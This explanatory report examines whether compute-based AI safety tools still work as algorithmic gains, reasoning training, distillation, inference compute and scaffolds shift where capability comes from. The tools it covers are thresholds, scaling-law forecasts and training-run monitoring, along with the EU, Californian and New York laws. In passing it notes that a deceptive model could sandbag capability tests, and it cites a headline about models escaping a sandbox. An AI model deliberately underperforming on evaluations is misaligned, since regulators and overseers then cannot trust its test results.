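# Do AI safety strategies based on training compute still work when algorithms drive progress?

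## Training compute and the other sources of AI progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For most of the past decade, models became more capable largely because developers used more of it. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Several strategies for AI safety therefore treat the size of a training run as a sign of how dangerous the resulting model may be. This measure is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing proprietary details. It also rises with cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on the companies with the most money.

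Larger training runs are only one source of progress. Developers also find methods that need fewer operations, add later stages of training, let finished models work longer on each problem, and connect them to tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by international experts, found that, since January 2025, improvements had come increasingly from later stages of training and from compute used to run finished models, rather than from model size alone. A regulator who watches only the size of training runs could miss this progress.

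### How developers train and run a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer breaks a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

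Post-training shapes that base model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training program rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a computer program passes its tests. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

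Training compute has shifted from pre-training towards reasoning training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, wrote in a 2025 article with policy staff from Google DeepMind that pre-training took up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. They estimated that by 2025 compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and that it could soon make up most of the total.

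Inference means running a trained model. A user can spend more inference compute on a problem by letting the model reason longer, or by collecting many attempts and choosing the best. Most current products also place a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory or a way to divide up work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a "harness" and describes a loop in which the program writes a prompt, calls the model, runs any tool the model requests, and returns the result for the next step.

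Distillation can be used in more than one of these stages. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model, and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the training compute.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP per second instead measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled.

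For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explained the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as many operations because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the program must compute how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

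For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text but stays small for large models that read fairly short passages. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked the formula against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10 per cent. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and N should count only those.

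Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware records. The method in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. One example assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run would need about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 15 days on 10,000 chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them would be a reason to investigate.

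Inference uses only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations. For the 70-billion-parameter model that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14. The developer could serve 45 billion such replies before inference compute equalled training compute. A single query therefore uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although all the queries to a popular service can together use more than training did.

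What counts as training compute is partly a convention. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, to train the reward models that score outputs in reinforcement learning, and to do exploratory research that leads to more efficient techniques. Two models with the same official figure can therefore have taken very different amounts of compute to develop.

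### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had found a regular relation of this kind in 2020, and had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, revised the advice two years later. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

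L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, but they turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the formula with these values fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these, doubling the parameters removes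 about 21 per cent of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 22 per cent of the data term.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula that, for a fixed training budget C, the best number of tokens per parameter varies as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). Because a and b are nearly equal, this exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes with scale. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, while the model in the example above has 214. The ratio of 20 minimises error for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects many users has reason to train a smaller model for longer.

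Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. For the run with 15 trillion tokens, which uses nearly eleven times as much compute as Chinchilla, it gives 1.93. Most of the loss is irreducible, which makes these differences look tiny. The reducible part falls from 0.16 for Chinchilla to 0.11 for the longer run.

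The formula's constants describe a particular architecture, dataset and training procedure, and a change in any of these requires a new fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that even when these stay the same, the formula describes the original data well overall but predicts the loss of larger models less accurately as the gap in compute between them and the models used for the fit widens.

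The formula also does not predict any particular skill. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Some skills have also appeared abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics quoted in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since users need sums to be exactly right. Either way, forecasters cannot tell from a future model's loss alone whether it will be able to carry out a cyberattack, for example.

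### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares two methods using compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C and the new method reaches it with C/f, the gain is f. A method here includes the network's architecture, the procedure for adjusting parameters, and the split of the budget between model size and data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since a reference date.

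Suppose a developer repeats the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date. The chips perform the same number of operations, but the effective compute is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. The developer could instead match the original model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the increase in capability for a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP of actual training compute, so the better model would exceed it if trained with the old methods but stays below it with the new ones.

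The gain f can vary with scale. One example is the gain from Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data, which is an algorithmic improvement. Before 2022, many developers trained their large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. By the corrected formula, matching Chinchilla's loss with that much data would have taken about 2.2 trillion parameters and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. No number of parameters would have matched the 15-trillion-token run's loss, because with 300 billion tokens the data term keeps the loss above 1.94 however large the model is. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, so they are more useful as an illustration of how the gain grows with scale than as measurements of it.

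A scale-dependent improvement is an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with training compute. Such improvements complicate any estimate of how fast algorithms advance, because the measured gain from an old invention keeps rising as developers move to larger training runs, even if nobody has invented anything since.

### Three strategies and four shared assumptions

Three safety strategies rely on these quantities. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, a safety test or a ban applies. Scaling-law forecasts extend the trend from existing models to larger ones, so developers and governments can prepare for dangerous capabilities. Training-run monitoring checks what large groups of chips are used for, so an authority can detect an undeclared run or verify that a developer has kept to a limit.

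The strategies share four assumptions, though they do not all lean on each one equally:

1. More training compute means more capability.
2. The relation between compute and capability is stable over time.
3. Dangerous models need large training runs.
4. A model's capability is mostly fixed when training ends.

A fixed numerical threshold that a legislature sets to identify dangerous models depends on all four claims. Forecasting depends most on stability, because extrapolating from last year's models assumes that next year's will follow the same curve. It doesn't depend on dangerous models needing large runs, since a forecaster can fit a curve at any scale. Monitoring depends little on the curve's exact shape. It depends mainly on dangerous models needing more chips than anyone can easily hide, and also on the danger arising during training rather than later, on the ordinary servers that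 run finished models.

Better pre-training algorithms would first break the assumption of stability. With any given method, a larger run would still beat a smaller one, but each new method would shift the curve relating compute to capability. Over a longer period, better algorithms would also reduce the need for large runs, because the compute required for a fixed capability would fall. How fast it falls is an empirical question. Epoch AI regards this as the easier problem for regulators, who could update their thresholds from time to time if pre-training algorithms were all that changed. Scale-dependent improvements also shift the curve but help small developers less, because most of the benefit goes to whoever already has the largest runs.

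Post-training weakens the link between training compute and capability. Total training compute counts operations from every stage equally, but according to Epoch AI, an additional operation of reasoning training improved the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 far more than an additional operation of pre-training. A model trained with less total compute could therefore be more capable than one trained with more. Updating the threshold does not solve this, because the right number would depend on how each developer divided its compute among the stages.

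Distillation only partly removes the need for large training runs, because the student model can be trained in a small run but its teacher usually required a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the most capable models, since it requires an existing teacher, but that it can speed the spread of their abilities. A monitor who caught every large run would still see where a new capability first arose, but could miss the later copies.

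Inference compute and scaffolds break the assumption that capability is mostly fixed when training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make this case in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They also identify restricted assets as a source of gains. For example, a government could combine a model with classified data that its developer never had for testing. Inference compute can also reduce the need for large training runs, because within limits a smaller model that works longer can match a larger one.

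These gains may still depend on the size of the original training run. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations of scaffolds used models at or near the frontier. If scaffolds and long reasoning mainly amplify a good base model, training compute remains a fair guide to which models deserve attention, even where it no longer measures what they can do in use. It is no longer a fair guide if these methods can substitute for a good base model. Goemans and colleagues also argue that risk can grow even if the frontier doesn't advance, because more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available capabilities improve.

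## The case for keeping compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that regulators need an easy way to choose which models to examine closely, and that nothing else they can measure before training works as well. They concede that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case at length in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They connect compute to risk through three correlations: more compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None is perfect. Risk in particular also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well society can withstand the attempt.

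### A first filter

Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler limit the role of thresholds. A threshold can justify fairly light duties, such as notifying the government of a large training run and testing the resulting model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system, in which models are selected for evaluation by their training compute and deployment depends on the results.

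Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full ecological risk assessment only where the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. Regulators can use the number of users to identify where harm would matter most, even though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

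One reason to prefer compute for the first stage is that a developer can estimate it before training, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested. A rule that requires good security during training needs a trigger that works that early.

Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than thresholds based on test scores. With a given set of methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model. If the threshold were based on test scores, the developer could choose convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

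This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because it depends on methods staying fixed. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as gradual progress that regulators can follow, rather than as a form of evasion. But a developer can now reach the same capability without a larger training run, for example through distillation or longer reasoning at inference. If the official compute count excludes these alternatives, the developer can lower its count and give up less capability than it would with fixed methods.

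Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute, which adjusts training compute for algorithmic progress. Calculating it requires a measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on one. If a regulator chose loss, the figure would be fairly easy to obtain but would track risk little better than training compute alone. If the regulator chose a benchmark, developers could manipulate the results. Either way, the figure would be available only after training, and publishing it could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to competitors. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute only for companies' internal use, such as deciding when to pause and test a model.

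### Why the largest runs usually meet new dangers first

A filter based on compute would fail if new dangers tended to appear first in small training runs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they usually should not, even when algorithms improve quickly. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

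p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. Both improve over time, which has two effects.

The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that developers get more performance from a given budget. An advance that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the largest developer build a better one.

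Suppose three developers can afford training runs of 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, and that a dangerous capability would take 10^28 FLOP with current methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the budgets stay fixed, the largest developer reaches the capability after about two years, the middle one after about six and the smallest after about ten and a half. When the middle developer reaches it, the largest still has a hundred times as much effective compute, and by then may have encountered dangers that nobody else can yet produce.

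The example assumes that everyone has the same algorithms. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to have better ones in practice, because they can hire more researchers and have become reluctant to publish their findings. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. A smaller developer with a secret method could overtake them only if the method's advantage exceeded the gap in compute. In the example, the method would have to be more than a hundred times as efficient as the leader's.

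The order can also break down when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute has barely improved them since. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, smaller developers will catch up with the leaders, and a better model may offer little help with defence.

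Specialised models are a more immediate exception. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, at about 10^20 FLOP, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3's. They warn that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower reporting threshold for such tools. It required reports on most models above 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense, because researchers had found little evidence of scaling laws for these tools and because so many groups could afford to train one.

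The release or theft of a model's parameters can remove the delay before others have its capabilities, though it doesn't change who reaches them first. A developer that publishes parameters gives everyone the result of a training run that few could afford, and cannot take it back. The largest developers may also fail to notice dangerous capabilities in their own models. Pilz and colleagues point out that some may be discovered only after a model is widely available, which is an argument for making thorough tests the second stage of the filter.

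Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The access effect eventually brings each capability within reach of developers below any fixed threshold. Until then, oversight gives governments a warning period in which to prepare defences or restrict the spread of a particular capability. The faster algorithms improve, the shorter this period is. Its value also depends on whether defence is possible, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always is in biotechnology.

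### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act comes close to using training compute as a first filter. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute.

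The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, capability test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. This power lets the Commission respond to a small model that better algorithms have made dangerous, but the response may come late because test results and user numbers exist only after training.

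Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware comes from a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 FLOP, but they do not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the 10^25 figure and mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk AI systems.

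The EU count is broad. A recital, which guides the interpretation of the Act, includes all compute for activities that enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The count excludes compute that users need for inference after release, as well as the teacher models and exploratory research mentioned earlier.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, the EU method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Unless a court reads California's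 list as merely illustrative, SB 53 counts only the 8 × 10^25, which is below its threshold.

SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

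New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a somewhat different test from California's. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. To cover a route that California's definition leaves out, the original text also included any model distilled from such a model if the new model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

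Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, which is less than any of these laws count. They argued that the known scaling laws described pre-training, and that including fine-tuning would require repeated measurement because developers and their customers fine-tune a model many times. They also observed that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This last reason no longer holds because reasoning training has grown rapidly.

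Repeated measurement is still difficult in practice. The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. That rule spares most companies that adapt existing models, but it also exempts a company whose modification uses little compute and has a large effect.

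### Which way to move the number

Compute thresholds will last only if someone revises them. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) told a California working group on frontier models that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based only on the size of the developer, but it expected any fixed number to fail by default. A threshold covers too much if large models turn out to pose few or manageable risks, and too little if better algorithms, distillation or inference scaling make smaller models dangerous. LawAI thought it entirely plausible that a law would make both mistakes at once, and warned that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless someone champions them.

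The two mistakes call for opposite corrections. Heim and Koessler note that a regulator who wants to keep covering a given level of capability must lower the threshold as algorithms improve. But the same improvements and cheaper chips also bring more universities and small companies above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Raising it could also make sense if models that once seemed worrying prove harmless or if society learns to defend itself against them.

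Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grew about 4.1 times a year in the median projection, and assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions observed from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The number of newly covered models would also rise every year.

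A relative threshold avoids this growth. If the threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, the median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will exceed it from 2025 to 2028. The count stays steady because it depends on how developers divide compute among models, and hardly at all on the total. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run takes a quarter of all training compute, the rest of that 90 per cent, or 65 per cent of the total, must go to models that each use between 2.5 and 25 per cent of the total, which leaves room for roughly 3 to 26 of them.

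These forecasts have a bias that matters more for the fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which omits many models far smaller than the frontier. As the frontier moves away from 10^25, the forecast for that threshold is increasingly likely to be too low. But the number of models subject to the EU's rules could still be smaller than the forecast, because some developers will not offer their models in Europe.

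Relative thresholds make regulation manageable, but they move away from any fixed level of danger. Suppose the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency triples, and a relative threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. After two years it would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold that kept covering the original capability would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 180 times lower. The relative threshold follows the performance effect and catches the models most likely to reveal new dangers, but catching the spread of known dangers through the access effect requires the falling threshold. No single threshold can do both, so a regulator that adopts a relative one needs another way to deal with capabilities that have already spread.

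A relative threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret, and it would make a developer's legal duties depend on how much compute its rivals had used. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators should keep the power to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically. They also read the EU's rule as partly relative already, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the Commission should update the 10^25 figure as the most advanced models change. If it does not, more providers will have grounds to argue that their models are well behind the most advanced.

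### Anthropic's proposal and the cost to smaller developers

Another fix is to keep a low compute threshold but exempt companies below a certain size. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and intended mainly for the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also publish the results and engage an independent evaluator.

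A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less training compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. It does not specify which stages of training count towards the 10^25 threshold. This matters little for the largest developers, because the threshold is low enough that their models exceed it however the compute is counted.

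David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill is too low. In October 2026 he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued on 30 November that the rules would therefore burden developers of much less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

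He is right about the compute figure taken alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, at an optimistic rental price for chips, and many start-ups can raise that much. But the June framework also considers revenue and research spending. A start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $300 million would fall outside it, however large its training runs. So would an independent developer or a university. The exemption resembles what investors in start-ups have requested. The venture capital firm a16z argues for revenue as the dividing line in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*.

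Part of the objection still holds. A successful start-up could pass $500 million in revenue with models far behind the frontier and still have to meet the same testing and reporting duties as the leaders. A higher or relative compute threshold would exempt it. The financial test also has a problem that Sacks does not mention. A company with modest revenue and an unusually efficient method could train a dangerous model and stay exempt, and better algorithms make this more likely.

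Sacks's complaint is fair if the draft bill places duties on every developer above 10^25 FLOP, but not if it keeps the framework's financial test, which exempts small developers. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the translation is faithful, the bill exempts small developers too.

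If the first-filter argument is right, the second stage of Anthropic's draft bill is a greater worry than the height of its threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that requires evaluators to meet standards, would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under Anthropic's version, Hashim writes, only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

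## The case for triggers based on capabilities, companies or deployed systems

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used far less compute than that. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needs. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, so it probably leaves out some models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

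McCandlish concluded that training compute is a weaker guide to progress than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. Regulators should therefore consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. He still defended the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic has proposed since June, and said it might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures.

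The disclosure is also relevant to David Sacks's complaint that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. EconoTimes had put the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, but most of the year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that, which is less than ten times the threshold.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and explained little about how Anthropic counts. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. It is less clear how he counts compute for a model that builds on an earlier one. California's count includes the original training run and the developer's later modifications. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model and 2 × 10^25 on each of two successive upgrades, the second upgrade has a legal total of 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. Counting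 only the newest stage would give 2 × 10^25.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions among the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several other Opus models took less. If he is right, SB 53's threshold still covers the most capable Claude models but misses others that are nearly as capable.

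A single model above the threshold would bring Anthropic under some of the law's duties. According to the California Department of Technology, the statute defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Given its revenue, Anthropic would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but when it released a smaller model, it would not have to make the disclosures required for a new frontier model.

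### An unstable relation between compute and risk

President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used a fixed number of operations to sort models into tiers of risk. Critics were already objecting in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk changes too much for a fixed number to work, and McCandlish's figures support their objection.

This goes further than saying that the correlation is imperfect, which Heim and Koessler concede. If the relation were noisy but stable, a regulator could set the threshold well below the level at which danger seemed likely and accept some false alarms. When the relation shifts, that safety margin shrinks. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a tenfold margin disappears in 2.1 years. A regulator could handle steady change by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but better post-training, data and tools can bring sudden gains that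 are larger for some models than for others. The relation also differs between dangers, as AlphaFold's small training run shows.

Governor Gavin Newsom had a related worry in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the legislator who later wrote SB 53. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone.

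The objection is strong against a fixed compute threshold that applies to every developer for years. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, such a threshold can cover a rival's model and miss an equally capable Claude model. The objection is weaker against using compute to compare models from the same developer and period, because those models usually share the same methods.

### Capability that arrives after testing

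Even a perfect measure of the finished model would miss what users add to it later. Goemans and colleagues argue that these additions make testing before release less effective. They describe three ways it can fail. A developer may not find a dangerous capability, may find one but be unable to control it, or may miss one whose consequences have become more severe. They focus on the capabilities that developers miss.

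A developer has limited time to try different scaffolds before releasing a model, whereas outside users can keep experimenting for as long as the model is available. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep system gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first AI agent of this kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Other groups, some with few resources, have since built systems that help find vulnerabilities automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once people know how to build a successful scaffold, they can copy it freely, even if the developer keeps the model's parameters secret.

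As base models improve, the gains from adding to them may become harder to predict. Simple additions, such as basic tool use, bring smaller gains to better models, but complex systems of several agents can bring larger ones. Future models might also keep learning after release. Their parameters would then change after testing, so the results would no longer describe the current model, and a model that had passed could become unsafe through accident or deliberate manipulation.

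This argument counts against capability triggers as well as compute thresholds. A test before release measures what a model can do with the testers' tools and budget. If users later find a better scaffold, the model may exceed the legal limit without any new training or testing. A capability trigger therefore needs repeated tests or monitoring of how people use the model.

Goemans and colleagues want to supplement rules for models, and they accept that the base model's quality may remain the main constraint on performance. Their examples show that capabilities can appear after release, but not how much capability is usually gained this way. The researchers call for better ways to measure it.

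### What could replace or supplement compute

A capability trigger would impose duties on the developer of any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, whether the developer relied on a large training run, an efficient algorithm or distillation. SB 53 already contains some of the necessary wording. Its definition of catastrophic risk, according to LexBlog, includes expert-level help with creating or releasing chemical or biological weapons. The definition specifies which harms developers must manage, and a capability trigger would use similar wording to decide which models the law covers.

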